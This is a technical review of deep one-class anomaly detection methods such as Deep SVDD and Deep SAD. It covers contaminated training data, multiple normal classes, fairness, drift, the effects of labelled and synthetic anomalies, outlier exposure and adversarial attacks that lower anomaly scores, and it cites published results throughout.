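Suspicious inputs could also serve as examples of anomalies. In *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) alternate between guessing which inputs in a batch are anomalies and updating the network with one loss for normal inputs and another for anomalies. For Deep SVDD, these losses are d and 1/d, as in Deep SAD, where d is the squared distance from c.

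The user supplies an assumed contamination rate α. The method ranks the inputs by the difference between their two losses, here d − 1/d, and labels the top fraction α as anomalies. Since d − 1/d rises with d, these are the inputs farthest from c. The method is therefore Deep SAD trained on labels from its own scores.

Mistakes can reinforce themselves. If a normal input is labelled an anomaly because it lies far from the centre, training pushes it farther out, and it keeps the wrong label. A "soft" version of the method therefore gives each suspected anomaly the average of the normal and anomaly losses. With the Deep SVDD losses, this average is ½(d + 1/d), which is smallest at d = 1. Training therefore pushes suspected anomalies outwards only if d < 1. It still pulls those with d > 1 inwards, though at most half as strongly as it pulls normal inputs.

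Qiu and colleagues demonstrated the method with Deep SVDD only on a small two-dimensional example, where the boundary improved visibly. Their main figures are for NTL, a detector that learns its own transformations of the data. The table gives its AUC with contaminated training data:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 10% | Fashion-MNIST, 10% | Surveillance video, 10% | Surveillance video, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
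| Treat all data as normal | 91.3% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 76.0% |
| Remove suspects | 93.5% | 89.1% | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| Label suspects (hard) | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 59.6% |
| Label suspects (soft) | 94.9% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 79.2% |

With clean data, NTL reached 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST, so labelling the suspects recovered most of the performance lost to contamination. On video with 20% contamination, however, the hard version was 16.4 points worse than leaving the contamination untreated, so the soft version is safer. The assumed contamination rate α need not be exact. On CIFAR-10, an error of five percentage points in α lowered the hard version's AUC by at most 1.4 points. It is unclear how far these gains carry over to Deep SVDD, whose initial ranking is much less accurate on CIFAR-10 and would therefore produce more wrong labels.

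*IMPACT* (2026) takes a similar approach to time series. It estimates how much each training example influences the model, uses this to find likely hidden anomalies, and relabels them. On two datasets, accuracy rose as contamination increased. But the hidden anomalies came from the pool of test anomalies, so finding them gave the detector examples of the kinds of anomaly it would be tested on. The method would probably improve detection of new kinds less.

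### Cleaning the data first

Some recent methods remove suspected anomalies before the main detector is trained. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder and records how closely it reconstructs each input over the first few epochs. Reconstruction quality changes in a similar way for most normal inputs, so the method discards inputs that follow an unusual pattern. It doesn't require the contamination rate, and any detector can use the cleaned data. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, F1 scores improved by an average of 11.2%.

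*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) splits the training data into random subsets and trains a model on each. All the models learn the common normal patterns, but a rare anomaly appears in only some subsets, so the models disagree about it. The method uses this disagreement to decide what to remove. If the same kind of anomaly is common enough to appear in every subset, the models disagree about it less.

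A user who can't retrain the detector has fewer options. One is to correct it after training, as *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) proposes.

### Asking an expert

An expert can decide whether some of the doubtful inputs are anomalies. Usually the expert is shown the inputs with the highest scores, but the detector may already handle those well. In *Active Anomaly Detection based on Deep One-class Classification*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead look for the distance from c at which about half the inputs are anomalies, and ask the expert about inputs near it.

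They first check inputs at the sphere that contains a share q = 80% of the data. If a share r of these inputs are anomalies, they reduce q by 2(1 − q)(r − ½). For example, q falls to 70% if three quarters are anomalies and rises to 90% if one quarter are. They repeat this five times, checking about 1% of the data each time, and retrain the detector after each round.

The retraining loss compares pairs of one known normal input and one known anomaly. If their scores are s and a, respectively, the pair adds log(1 + s/a) to the loss, up to a constant factor. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so this loss has no built-in length scale, unlike Deep SAD's inverse distance. Retraining also stops pulling on unlabelled inputs that score above the median of the known anomalies.

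On seven tabular datasets, this combination gave the best average results in most comparisons. With the Deep SAD loss, however, choosing inputs at random worked better than choosing them near the boundary. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how little Deep SAD uses inputs that the expert confirms as normal. At η = 1, the loss treats them the same as unlabelled inputs.

Before any labelling, they found anomalies mixed with normal data in the latent space for both forms of Deep SVDD, though the area nearest c still held relatively more normal inputs. They attribute this to normal inputs dominating the average gradient, so that each training step mostly benefits those inputs. This explanation is less convincing than the observation, because the average they use is 2(m − c), where m is the mean output, and this is zero at the start of training, when c equals m.

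### Several kinds of normal

Even a dataset without anomalies may not have a single centre. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description* (2025) gives the example of credit card data, in which customers follow several distinct spending patterns.

Suppose two equally common kinds of normal data have mean outputs a distance D apart, and each has variance v around its own mean. If the center c is halfway between the means, the one-class loss is v + D²/4. For v = 1 and D = 10, the distance between the means contributes 25 of the total loss of 26, so training mostly reduces that distance.

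If the network cannot bring the two groups together, the sphere has to cover both groups and the space between them. Suppose each group fits in a ball of radius 2 and the balls' centers are 10 apart. A single ball around both then needs a radius of 7. In two dimensions, its area is about six times the combined area of the two small circles. In ten dimensions, its volume is about 138,000 times the combined volume of the two small balls. The point halfway between the groups, where there may be no normal data, gets the lowest possible anomaly score.

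If the network maps both kinds of normal data close together, it has to ignore whatever distinguishes them. A detector trained on red and green apples might learn to ignore colour, and then accept a brown apple.

Multi-sphere methods give each kind its own centre. DMSVDD, an extension of Deep SVDD, learns several spheres and assigns each training input to one of them, usually the nearest, without using class labels. The method in *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, called IMHD-AD, requires a label for the kind of each normal input. For class k, with centre Cₖ and radius Rₖ, let

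sₖ(x) = ‖φ(x) − Cₖ‖² − Rₖ²,

which is negative inside the sphere. Training minimises

Σₖ [Rₖ² + (1/νnₖ) Σ_own max{0, sₖ(x)} + (1/μmₖ) Σ_other max{0, −sₖ(x)}]

plus weight decay. The first inner sum runs over the nₖ inputs of class k and penalises those outside their own sphere. The second runs over the mₖ inputs of the other normal classes and penalises those inside it. The anomaly score is the smallest sₖ(x), so the detector accepts an input that lies in any of the spheres.

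The experiments treated two or three classes as normal and the rest as anomalies. The table gives the AUC averaged over the five combinations of classes tested in each case:

| Normal classes | Dataset | Deep SVDD | DMSVDD | IMHD-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | MNIST | 91.5% | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| Two | Fashion-MNIST | 84.6% | 80.5% | 96.7% |
| Two | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 69.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | MNIST | 83.1% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
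| Three | Fashion-MNIST | 73.1% | 81.2% | 96.7% |
| Three | CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 71.0% | 89.2% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Deep SVDD did clearly worse with three normal classes than with two. On CIFAR-10, it was close to chance with either number. With a single normal class, it scored 92.8% on MNIST and 89.2% on Fashion-MNIST in the 2019 experiments, but those used different networks and training.

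The comparison with DMSVDD shows the effect of extra spheres most directly, because neither method uses class labels. With two normal classes, the extra spheres helped only on CIFAR-10, but with three they helped on all the datasets. IMHD-AD's much larger lead also reflects its use of labels, which train the network to keep features that distinguish the classes. *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) had already noted that Deep SVDD does not use such labels.

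The paper's accuracy measure makes its figures harder to interpret. It computes a one-against-rest AUC for each normal class and averages the results. If "the rest" included the other normal class, a single score that separated both normal classes perfectly from the anomalies could average at most about 94.4%, because ranking one normal class above the other would not raise the average. Deep SVDD scored 96.5% on the digits 0 and 6, so either the rest contained only anomalies, or Deep SVDD had a separate model for each class, in which case this was not a test of one sphere against several. The paper also lists only one random seed for IMHD-AD.

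Using more spheres does not stop a network from mapping anomalies into them. In a two-dimensional test with four normal classes and an arc-shaped group of anomalies, a linear version of IMHD-AD kept the anomalies separate from the normal data. A deeper network classified the normal data with 97.4% accuracy and shrank the average radius from 0.64 to 0.29, but its AUC for anomalies was only 57.8% because it mapped them into the normal regions.

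Unlabelled data alone also can't establish whether a small, separate cluster is a rare kind of normal or a repeated anomaly. A method that gives the cluster its own sphere will treat it as normal, while one that cleans the data may remove it.

### Unequal false alarms for rare groups

When the data describe people, the detector can raise more false alarms for minorities. Suppose that a fifth of the normal data belong to a smaller group, whose mean output is a distance D from that of the larger group. Training places c at the overall mean, which is 0.2D from the larger group's mean and 0.8D from the smaller group's. The smaller group's mean therefore starts with 16 times the squared distance from c. Training reduces both distances, but because the smaller group supplies fewer examples, the network may learn less about how its members vary.

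Zhang and Davidson (2020), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested this on photographs of celebrities. The normal class was faces labelled attractive, and the anomalies were faces labelled plain. The training set had 16,000 women and 4,000 men, while the test set had equal numbers of men and women in each class. Deep SVDD flagged 1,146 men and 854 women. Since both groups had the same number of anomalies, it must have raised more false alarms for men, missed more anomalies among women, or both.

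They judged fairness by the ratio of the two groups' flag rates and compared it with the 80% rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Here the ratio was about 75%. Discarding photographs of women until the training set was balanced raised it above 80%. Balancing the training set also improved the ratio on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, but not to 80%, and worsened it on a mixture of two collections of handwritten digits.

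Group size is not the only reason Deep SVDD flags one group more than another. Another test trained the model on handwritten digits, half in their original colours and half inverted. Deep SVDD flagged 1,041 images of one version and 743 of the other. A group that varies more, or whose features the network handles less well, can end up farther from the centre c even if it is not a minority.

To correct this, Zhang and Davidson add a second network that tries to predict a person's group from φ(x). They train the first network to minimise

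L_SVDD − λL_D,

where L_D is the second network's prediction error. The first network thus learns to bring normal data close to c while making the groups hard to tell apart. On the celebrity photographs, the detector then flagged 1,020 men and 980 women, and on all four datasets the ratio passed 80%. The AUC fell slightly on three of the datasets and rose slightly on the photographs. Training on the photographs took about six times as long, and the method needs to know each training example's group.

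A detector can flag two groups at different rates even if its false alarm rates are equal. If 10% of one group and 20% of another are anomalous, a perfect detector would raise no false alarms but would flag the second group twice as often and fail the 80% rule. This could apply to COMPAS, where "anomalous" meant being arrested again within two years, because the two groups may have had different rearrest rates.

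The remedies for contamination can make the problem worse. Reweighting gives little weight to inputs far from c, and cleaning removes unusual ones, so both could discard much of a rare but normal group. Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that rare cases can carry useful information, but assume in their method that anomalies in the training data are harmful noise. Before removing suspected anomalies, a user should check whether they come mostly from one group.

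### When normal behaviour changes

Normal data can also change after training, which is known as drift. Deep SVDD and Deep SAD keep their weights and centre fixed, so the effect of drift depends on which features the network uses. The most damaging changes are in features that were steady during training. In the version of the motor detector where the voltage varies a little, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around 1, the network ignores temperature, so a hot summer would not affect its scores. But if the voltage is Gaussian and the threshold gives 5% false alarms, a rise in the average supply voltage from 1 to 1.2 would make the detector flag about half of all normal motors.

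There is little direct evidence on how drift affects these two methods. *AnoShift* (2022) provides a way to test this using network traffic collected over more than ten years and divided by date. It found clear changes in the traffic over time, and a simple training technique that accounted for them improved performance by about 3%.

Retraining on recent data to correct for drift can bring contamination back, because nobody has yet checked the new data for anomalies. Ozbek and colleagues list unsafe retraining among the ways attack data can enter a training set. If a fault develops slowly, repeated retraining may cause the detector to classify it as normal.

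## When do labelled anomalies make detection worse?

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* concludes that training with labels "should always be preferred" whenever some are available. The paper's tests support this advice when the known anomalies are a fair sample of later ones. On six standard tabular datasets, the labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training data and came from the same pool as the test anomalies. Deep SAD beat Deep SVDD on all six, and on Thyroid the AUC rose from 72.0% to 98.6%.

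In the same paper, SSAD, the kernel method that also uses labelled anomalies, became less accurate on raw pixels as labelled anomalies from a single class made up more of the training set. As their share rose from zero to 20%, its AUC fell from 96.0% to 87.2% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.0% on Fashion-MNIST. Deep SAD's average AUCs rose, but an average over nine kinds of anomaly can rise while the detector loses its ability to find some of them.

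### Measuring the change in recall

Ye, Chen and Zheng examined each kind of anomaly separately in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021). They call Deep SVDD "semi-supervised" because it trains on normal data, and Deep SAD "supervised" because it also trains on labelled anomalies. In this report, Deep SVDD is a one-class method and Deep SAD is a semi-supervised one.

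Their measure is the relative scoring bias, which is the difference in recall between two detectors with the same false positive rate. Let s and s′ be the detectors' scores, and let τ and τ′ be thresholds that wrongly flag the same share of normal inputs. Then

ξ(s, s′) = P(s′(x) > τ′ | x is an anomaly) − P(s(x) > τ | x is an anomaly).

ξ is named after scoring bias, which is the gap between a detector's recall and the best recall that any detector of its type could reach. Subtracting the bias of s′ from the bias of s cancels the best recall and leaves the recall of s′ minus the recall of s. If s is Deep SVDD and s′ is Deep SAD, a positive ξ means that the labels raised recall.

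A theorem in the paper gives a number of validation inputs that is enough to estimate ξ to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If a share α of these inputs are anomalies, the number grows roughly as 1/(α²ε²). One part of the bound does not depend on how the scores are distributed:

(8/ε²) · ((2 − α)/α)² · log(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))).

For ε = δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this part alone comes to about five million inputs. That is far more than most users have, but the bound is very conservative. If both thresholds are already known, a standard approximation gives a requirement of at most about 1,500 anomalies, or 15,000 inputs, for the same precision.

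The rest of the bound seems to contain a mistake. It uses two constants, one limiting how steeply the anomalies' score distribution can rise and the other how quickly the threshold can move. The published formula divides the first by the second, but the proof leads to their product. Multiplying every score by ten would make the ratio a hundred times smaller without changing either detector. The correction does not affect how the bound depends on α and ε.

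### Known anomalies that resemble normal data

Ye and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on one normal class and Deep SAD on the same class plus labelled anomalies, and set both thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. On Fashion-MNIST, the normal class was tops, with 6,000 training images, and Deep SAD also received 600 labelled anomalies when these came from a single class. The table gives the recall for each kind of anomaly, averaged over 100 runs:

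| Test anomaly | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD, shirts labelled | Deep SAD, sneakers labelled | Deep SAD, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
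| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Shirts look much like tops, and Deep SVDD misses most of them. Labelling shirts makes Deep SAD much better at finding shirts, pullovers and coats, but it then misses most of the boots that Deep SVDD catches. Average recall over the nine kinds of anomaly still rises from 35% to 43%, so a user who looked only at the average would conclude that the labels had helped.

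Sneakers look very different from tops. Labelling sneakers improves recall on footwear and bags and leaves the other kinds almost unchanged. Labelling both shirts and sneakers gives the best average recall, 70%, but the detector then finds only 5% of trousers. Ye and colleagues point out that trousers are relatively unlike both labelled classes. Apart from trousers, much of the recall lost by labelling only shirts was recovered when just a tenth of the labelled anomalies were sneakers and the rest were shirts. Recall on boots, for example, was 87% with this mix.

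The contrast was even sharper in measurements of mobile-phone spectrum, where the normal class was ordinary use and the anomalies were two kinds of narrowband attack and two kinds of wideband attack. Deep SVDD caught 99% of each wideband kind but at most 3% of either narrowband kind. Deep SAD, trained with labels for one narrowband kind, caught 99% of that kind and 93% of the other, but only 38% and 50% of the two wideband kinds.

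Labelling one of the wideband kinds didn't make detection worse, but it barely improved it, because Deep SVDD already caught nearly all the wideband attacks and Deep SAD still missed at least 94% of each narrowband kind. The labels that caused harm were therefore also the ones that helped Deep SAD catch attacks that Deep SVDD had missed.

In a test on satellite images of soil, the normal class was very damp grey soil. Labelling examples of damp grey soil as anomalous raised recall on damp grey soil from 12% to 81%, but lowered recall on soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%. Labelling red soil, which looks less like the normal class, raised recall on every kind of anomaly.

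The problem also occurs without the inverse loss. With shirts as the labelled anomalies, hypersphere classification gave almost the same results as Deep SAD. Autoencoders trained with labelled shirts also lost recall on trousers and sneakers, though they still detected 90% of boots.

The link with similarity rests on few comparisons, because each dataset had one normal class and at most two choices of labelled class, apart from the mixtures. There is also at least one possible exception, since hypersphere classification with sneakers labelled found only 11% of trousers, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD, though the results for hypersphere classification varied a lot between runs. A user who knows several kinds of anomaly can test for harm directly by leaving out one kind, training with and without labels for the others, and comparing recall on the kind left out.

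### How pushing one kind away can hide another

The motor detector shows how this can happen. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is temperature and x₂ is voltage. If the voltage is perfectly steady and the centre is at 1, Deep SVDD learns the weights (0, 1) and ignores temperature.

Now suppose that a tenth of the training data are labelled anomalies, all of them motors running 20 degrees too hot at the rated voltage. With η = 1 and no weight decay, the Deep SAD loss is

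0.9 [62.5w₁² + (w₂ − 1)²] + 0.1/(20w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Starting from the same weights as before, training reaches the minimum at w₁ ≈ 0.041 and w₂ ≈ 1.129. The scores change as follows:

| Motor | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 10 degrees above usual | 0 | 0.29 |
| 20 degrees too hot, the labelled kind | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 times the rated voltage | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Training raises both weights to push the hot motors outwards. The larger voltage weight also raises the output of the low-voltage motor, which was below the centre, so this motor moves inwards. The normal motors spread out because the detector now responds to temperature. If the threshold is just high enough to accept all the normal motors, the detector misses every motor at its usual temperature whose voltage differs from the rated voltage but is between about 0.41 and 1.36 times it. Deep SVDD would have caught all of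 these.

If the labelled motors ran at three times the rated voltage instead, the best weights would be about (0, 1.04), almost the same as without labels. Those motors' outputs are already a distance of 2 from the centre, where the inverse loss pushes them only an eighth as hard as at a distance of 1. This fits the finding that labels for very unusual anomalies did little harm.

A network with many outputs could move the labelled kind of anomaly along a new direction without bringing any other kind closer to c. But the score sums the squared distances in all directions, so if the normal data spread out along the new direction, the threshold still has to rise for every kind of anomaly. The recall figures alone do not show which of the two effects harmed detection more in the experiments.

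### A classifier that learned to detect blue

An ordinary classifier can go wrong more easily, because any feature that separates the known anomalies from normal data lowers its loss. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) with coloured handwritten digits. The normal data were all red digits and ones of any colour, so a green seven was an anomaly.

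A classifier trained to separate the normal data from coloured letters had an AUC of 98%. When it was trained instead on real anomalies that were all blue, its AUC fell to 75%.

The study used counterfactual examples to examine what the classifier had learned. For each anomaly, a second network makes a small change meant to make the detector accept it. If the detector has learned the right rule, a green seven should become either red or a one. With the classifier trained on letters, the changes mostly followed this pattern. The classifier trained on blue anomalies had apparently learned that blue is anomalous, since a blue zero turned into something roughly like a normal digit but a cyan five and a yellow eight did not.

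The paper recommends training against a large unrelated collection, as with the letters, or using a semi-supervised objective, on the grounds that both are less prone to this bias. Its experiment supports only the first recommendation, because it did not include a semi-supervised detector trained on the blue anomalies. Deep SAD's results on boots and wideband attacks are a reason to be careful about relying on a semi-supervised objective.

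### Unrelated images as anomalies

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training detectors against a large auxiliary collection of outliers. They found that this improved detection in both text and images, including for kinds of anomalies missing from the collection. Such data are often easy to find, since almost any photograph on the web is an anomaly for a detector whose normal class is ships.

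Ruff and colleagues used such data to train the hypersphere classifier from *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*. An ordinary classifier accepts everything on one side of a plane in latent space, however far away, while the hypersphere classifier accepts a ball, here centred on the origin. For a network output z, the best version replaces the squared distance in the loss with

h(z) = √(‖z‖² + 1) − 1.

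The function h(z) grows like half the squared distance from the origin when z is close to it and like the distance itself when z is far away, which limits the influence of distant points. Each normal input adds h(z) to the loss, and each outlier adds −log(1 − exp(−h(z))).

Deep SVDD has to avoid a centre at the origin because the network could collapse to a constant output, but here the outliers give a constant output a high loss. Each training batch contained 128 normal images and 128 outliers, and on such a batch the average loss of a constant output is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 per image.

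The extended study by Liznerski and colleagues in 2022 covered six datasets. These are the average AUCs on the five other than CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Deep SAD | Hypersphere classifier | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 61.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Bird species | 59.0% | 81.1% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Textures | 56.8% | 72.4% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
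| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| MNIST | 97.6% | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

The outliers mattered much more than the choice of loss. They added at least 35 points on ImageNet but almost nothing on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, where the outliers were greyscale photographs and handwritten letters respectively. Part of the gain on photographic datasets may come from other changes in training. On CIFAR-10, for example, randomly altering the training images raised the hypersphere classifier's AUC from 91.8% to 96.1%.

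In the 2020 experiments, an ordinary classifier needed only 64 random photographs as outliers to beat the best earlier result on ImageNet, an AUC of 85.7%. By 2022 the best method without outliers had reached 91.6%, and a classifier needed about 256 photographs to beat it.

Liznerski and colleagues also searched for the best and worst single outlier image for each normal class. On CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier averaged 77.7% with the best image and 43.3% with the worst, which is below chance and more than 20 points below Deep SVDD without any outliers. An ordinary classifier fell as low as 26.3% on ten ImageNet classes. The search used the test labels, so these results are extremes, not what a random image would usually give. But the worst images more often had colours similar to those of the normal class, which agrees with the finding that labelled shirts harmed a detector for tops.

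### Can anomalies be sampled after all?

The usual argument for one-class methods, that anomalies are too varied for any sample to represent them, looks wrong, at least for images, if 64 photographs are enough. Ruff and colleagues suggest that each photograph contains many examples of what is not normal, from fine textures to overall shapes.

They tested the idea by blurring the outliers, which removes fine detail. Accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 dropped quickly even with slight blurring. This is consistent with their explanation, but there is a simpler one. Because only the outliers were blurred, the network could separate them from the normal images by sharpness alone, which would not help it detect sharp anomalies in the test. Also blurring the normal and test images would make the experiment more informative.

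The test anomalies in these benchmarks are also ordinary photographs. If ships are the normal class, the anomalies are cats, trucks and other familiar things, and a random web photograph is likely to resemble them in style, if not in subject. The outliers were therefore a reasonable sample of the broad population the anomalies came from, even though they included none of the test classes.

Random photographs help less with detecting manufacturing defects, because a photograph of a cat gives little information about what a damaged screw looks like. On MVTec AD, the hypersphere classifier trained with random photographs scored about 70% and an ordinary classifier 66%, while the best method at the time, which used pretrained features, reached about 99%. Adding more photographs hardly helped. The claim that anomalies cannot be sampled is too strong for benchmarks made from object categories,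 but it still holds for defects when the only available outliers are unrelated images.

The number of outliers a classifier needs also depends on the normal class. Both kinds of classifier needed more outliers to do well when nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were normal and the tenth was anomalous. Ruff and colleagues do not claim that ordinary classifiers solve anomaly detection in general, and they recommend moving to harder benchmarks such as MVTec AD.

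### Filling the gaps with synthetic anomalies

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give a mathematical account of why known anomalies alone can mislead a classifier. Let h₁(x) be the density of normal data and h₂(x) the density of the anomalies used in training. The ideal classifier accepts x if

h₁(x)/h₂(x) ≥ ρ,

where the threshold ρ sets the balance between false alarms and misses. If h₂ is the density of the known anomalies, the ratio can be large where normal data are rare, as long as known anomalies are even rarer there.

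In their blood pressure example, the normal data come from healthy patients and the known anomalies from patients with high blood pressure. If h₁ = 0.01 and h₂ = 0.0001 at some very low pressure, the ratio h₁/h₂ is 100, so with ρ = 1 the classifier accepts a patient with that pressure as healthy, although hardly any healthy patient has such a low reading.

The remedy is to add synthetic anomalies drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs. If the range has length 1 and half the training anomalies are synthetic, h₂ rises to about 0.5 at that pressure. The ratio falls to 0.02, so the classifier rejects the patient. With only synthetic anomalies, h₂ is constant, so the accepted region is a density level set, which is what one-class methods usually try to find. Adding known anomalies then adjusts this region instead of replacing it.

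The synthetic anomalies also make the learning problem easier. If normal data and known anomalies occupy neighbouring regions that do not overlap, the function the classifier must learn jumps from 1 to −1 at the border. A neural network with ReLU activations computes a continuous function, so it cannot reproduce the jump exactly. Under the paper's conditions, adding uniform synthetic anomalies makes the function to be learned continuous. Lau and colleagues use this to prove that a suitable network's error approaches the lowest possible error at the best achievable rate. They describe this as the first such guarantee for semi-supervised anomaly detection.

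The guarantee applies to classifiers and not to Deep SAD, whose loss does not estimate this ratio. Uniform samples also cover a high-dimensional space poorly. Almost every image made of random pixels looks like static, which a network can easily tell from a real photograph without learning anything about defects. Liznerski and colleagues similarly object that filling such a space would take massive numbers of samples. Still, synthetic anomalies improved results on the five real datasets that Lau and colleagues tested, sometimes for known as well as unknown anomalies. They also helped other classification-based methods.

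Synthetic anomalies can instead imitate plausible defects. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for 3D scans of industrial parts. It stores features of normal parts in one memory bank and features of real and synthetic defects in another, and bases the anomaly score on the distances to both. The normal examples therefore remain a separate reference when new kinds of defects are added to the other bank.

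### Labels from the detector's own ranking

Labels often come from people who check the inputs that a detector ranks as most anomalous. The labelled anomalies are therefore unrepresentative, because they are the kinds that the detector already finds.

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) measured the effect in auditing, where auditors can check only a small part of a company's accounts. Their paper, *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, used a public synthetic ledger with 102,429 entries and eight kinds of planted anomaly. They simulated an auditor reviewing highly ranked entries and retrained Deep SAD on the resulting labels.

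The number of anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of kinds rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. In each run, the anomalies found with the help of labels were concentrated in one kind. Retraining without labels found fewer anomalies on average but just as many kinds.

The top of the initial ranking can consist almost entirely of anomalies, yet contain mostly one kind. Gronewald and colleagues added five kinds of anomaly to four real ledgers. On the largest ledger, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies among their first 100 entries. At least 95.8 of those were of a single kind, payments or other postings to an account that the company had never used. An auditor who labelled these entries would give Deep SAD almost no examples of the other four kinds.

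## Can an input be altered to pass as normal?

A fraudster or an intruder may change an anomaly in small ways until its score falls below the threshold. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to mislead a model.

### The stop-sign experiment

When Ruff and colleagues introduced Deep SVDD, they tested whether it could detect attacks on a separate traffic-sign classifier. They trained each detector on 780 photographs of stop signs and tested it on 270 normal signs and 20 adversarial ones. They made the adversarial ones with Boundary Attack, which searches for a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong label.

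One-class Deep SVDD had an AUC of 80.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points over ten runs. The autoencoder reached 79.1 ± 3.0%, soft-boundary Deep SVDD 77.8 ± 4.9%, an isolation forest 73.8 ± 0.9% and kernel SVDD 67.5 ± 1.2%.

The gap between one-class Deep SVDD and the autoencoder is 1.2 points, about equal to its standard error over ten runs of each method. There are only 20 adversarial images, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by five points.

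A larger sample would still not have shown that Deep SVDD is secure, because the signs were altered to fool a classifier, with no attempt to lower their anomaly scores. The experiment therefore tested whether Deep SVDD could detect the side effects of an attack on a different model. It detected some of them, but it also gave very high scores to ordinary signs that were badly cropped or photographed from odd angles.

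### Why small changes can lower the score

The anomaly score is s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖², and its slope with respect to the input is

∇s(x) = 2J(x)ᵀ(φ(x) − c),

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs. If the rows of J(x) are linearly independent, this slope is zero only when φ(x) = c. Every input with a nonzero score then has some small change that lowers it. Anyone who has a copy of the detector can compute the slope, because the detector stores both the weights and the centre.

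The slope of the score is also a fairly reliable guide to lowering it. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* uses the fact that, for a piecewise-affine network such as one with ReLU activations, the score is quadratic along a straight line within each piece. The quadratic never curves downwards because the score is a squared distance, so a search within a piece can't get stuck in a false minimum.

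Small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each value by 4/255, about 1.6% of the full range, with random signs typically shifts the output by about 0.04. If the sign of each change is chosen to move the output in the desired direction, the total shift is 2.4, about 55 times as large. A detector that is very stable under random noise can therefore still be easy to mislead on purpose.

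Training on normal data does little to prevent an attacker from altering an anomaly to pass as normal. Like the smoke sensor in the motor example, a pixel pattern that never occurs in normal images has no effect on the training distances, so the network can stay sensitive to it. An attacker can then use the pattern to move an anomaly towards the centre c.

An attack is even easier if the network is insensitive to some directions in the input, because the attacker doesn't have to hide anomalies along them. The motor detector that doesn't respond to temperature accepts unaltered readings from an overheated motor. If that motor also runs at three times its rated voltage, an attacker only has to disguise the voltage.

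### Attacks aimed at the detector

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) tested Deep SVDD against an attack that lowered the scores of anomalies and raised those of normal images. The attack used projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the score in small steps and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. It took 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points.

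Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, had earlier tested seven related detectors, all based on reconstructing the input. Their attack was of the same kind but allowed larger changes. The table compares Deep SVDD with their plain autoencoder:

| Dataset | Deep SVDD, unaltered | Deep SVDD, changes up to 4/255 | Autoencoder, unaltered | Autoencoder, attacked |
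|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.8% | 8.2% | 96.4% | 5.1% (up to 25/255) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 7.9% | 89.2% | 8.8% (up to 16/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 8.7% | 55.0% | 3.4% (up to 8/255) |

Altering the images reduced Deep SVDD's average AUC over ten datasets from 67.3% to 4.1%. The allowed change was only 2/255 on the five datasets with larger images, which included photographs of skin lesions and manufacturing defects. More accurate detectors were no safer, and one that averaged 88.1% on unaltered images also fell to 4.1%.

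An AUC of 4% means that in 96% of pairs of one normal and one anomalous input, the detector scored the normal input as more anomalous. Reversing the scores would not help, because the attacker could reverse the attack too. But these figures come from altering both groups, so they overstate the danger from someone who can alter only the anomalies. As a rough estimate, if both groups' scores are Gaussian with equal spread and each group contributed half of the total shift, altering only the anomalies would leave Deep SVDD with an AUC of about 55% on MNIST, slightly better than guessing, and 31% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing.

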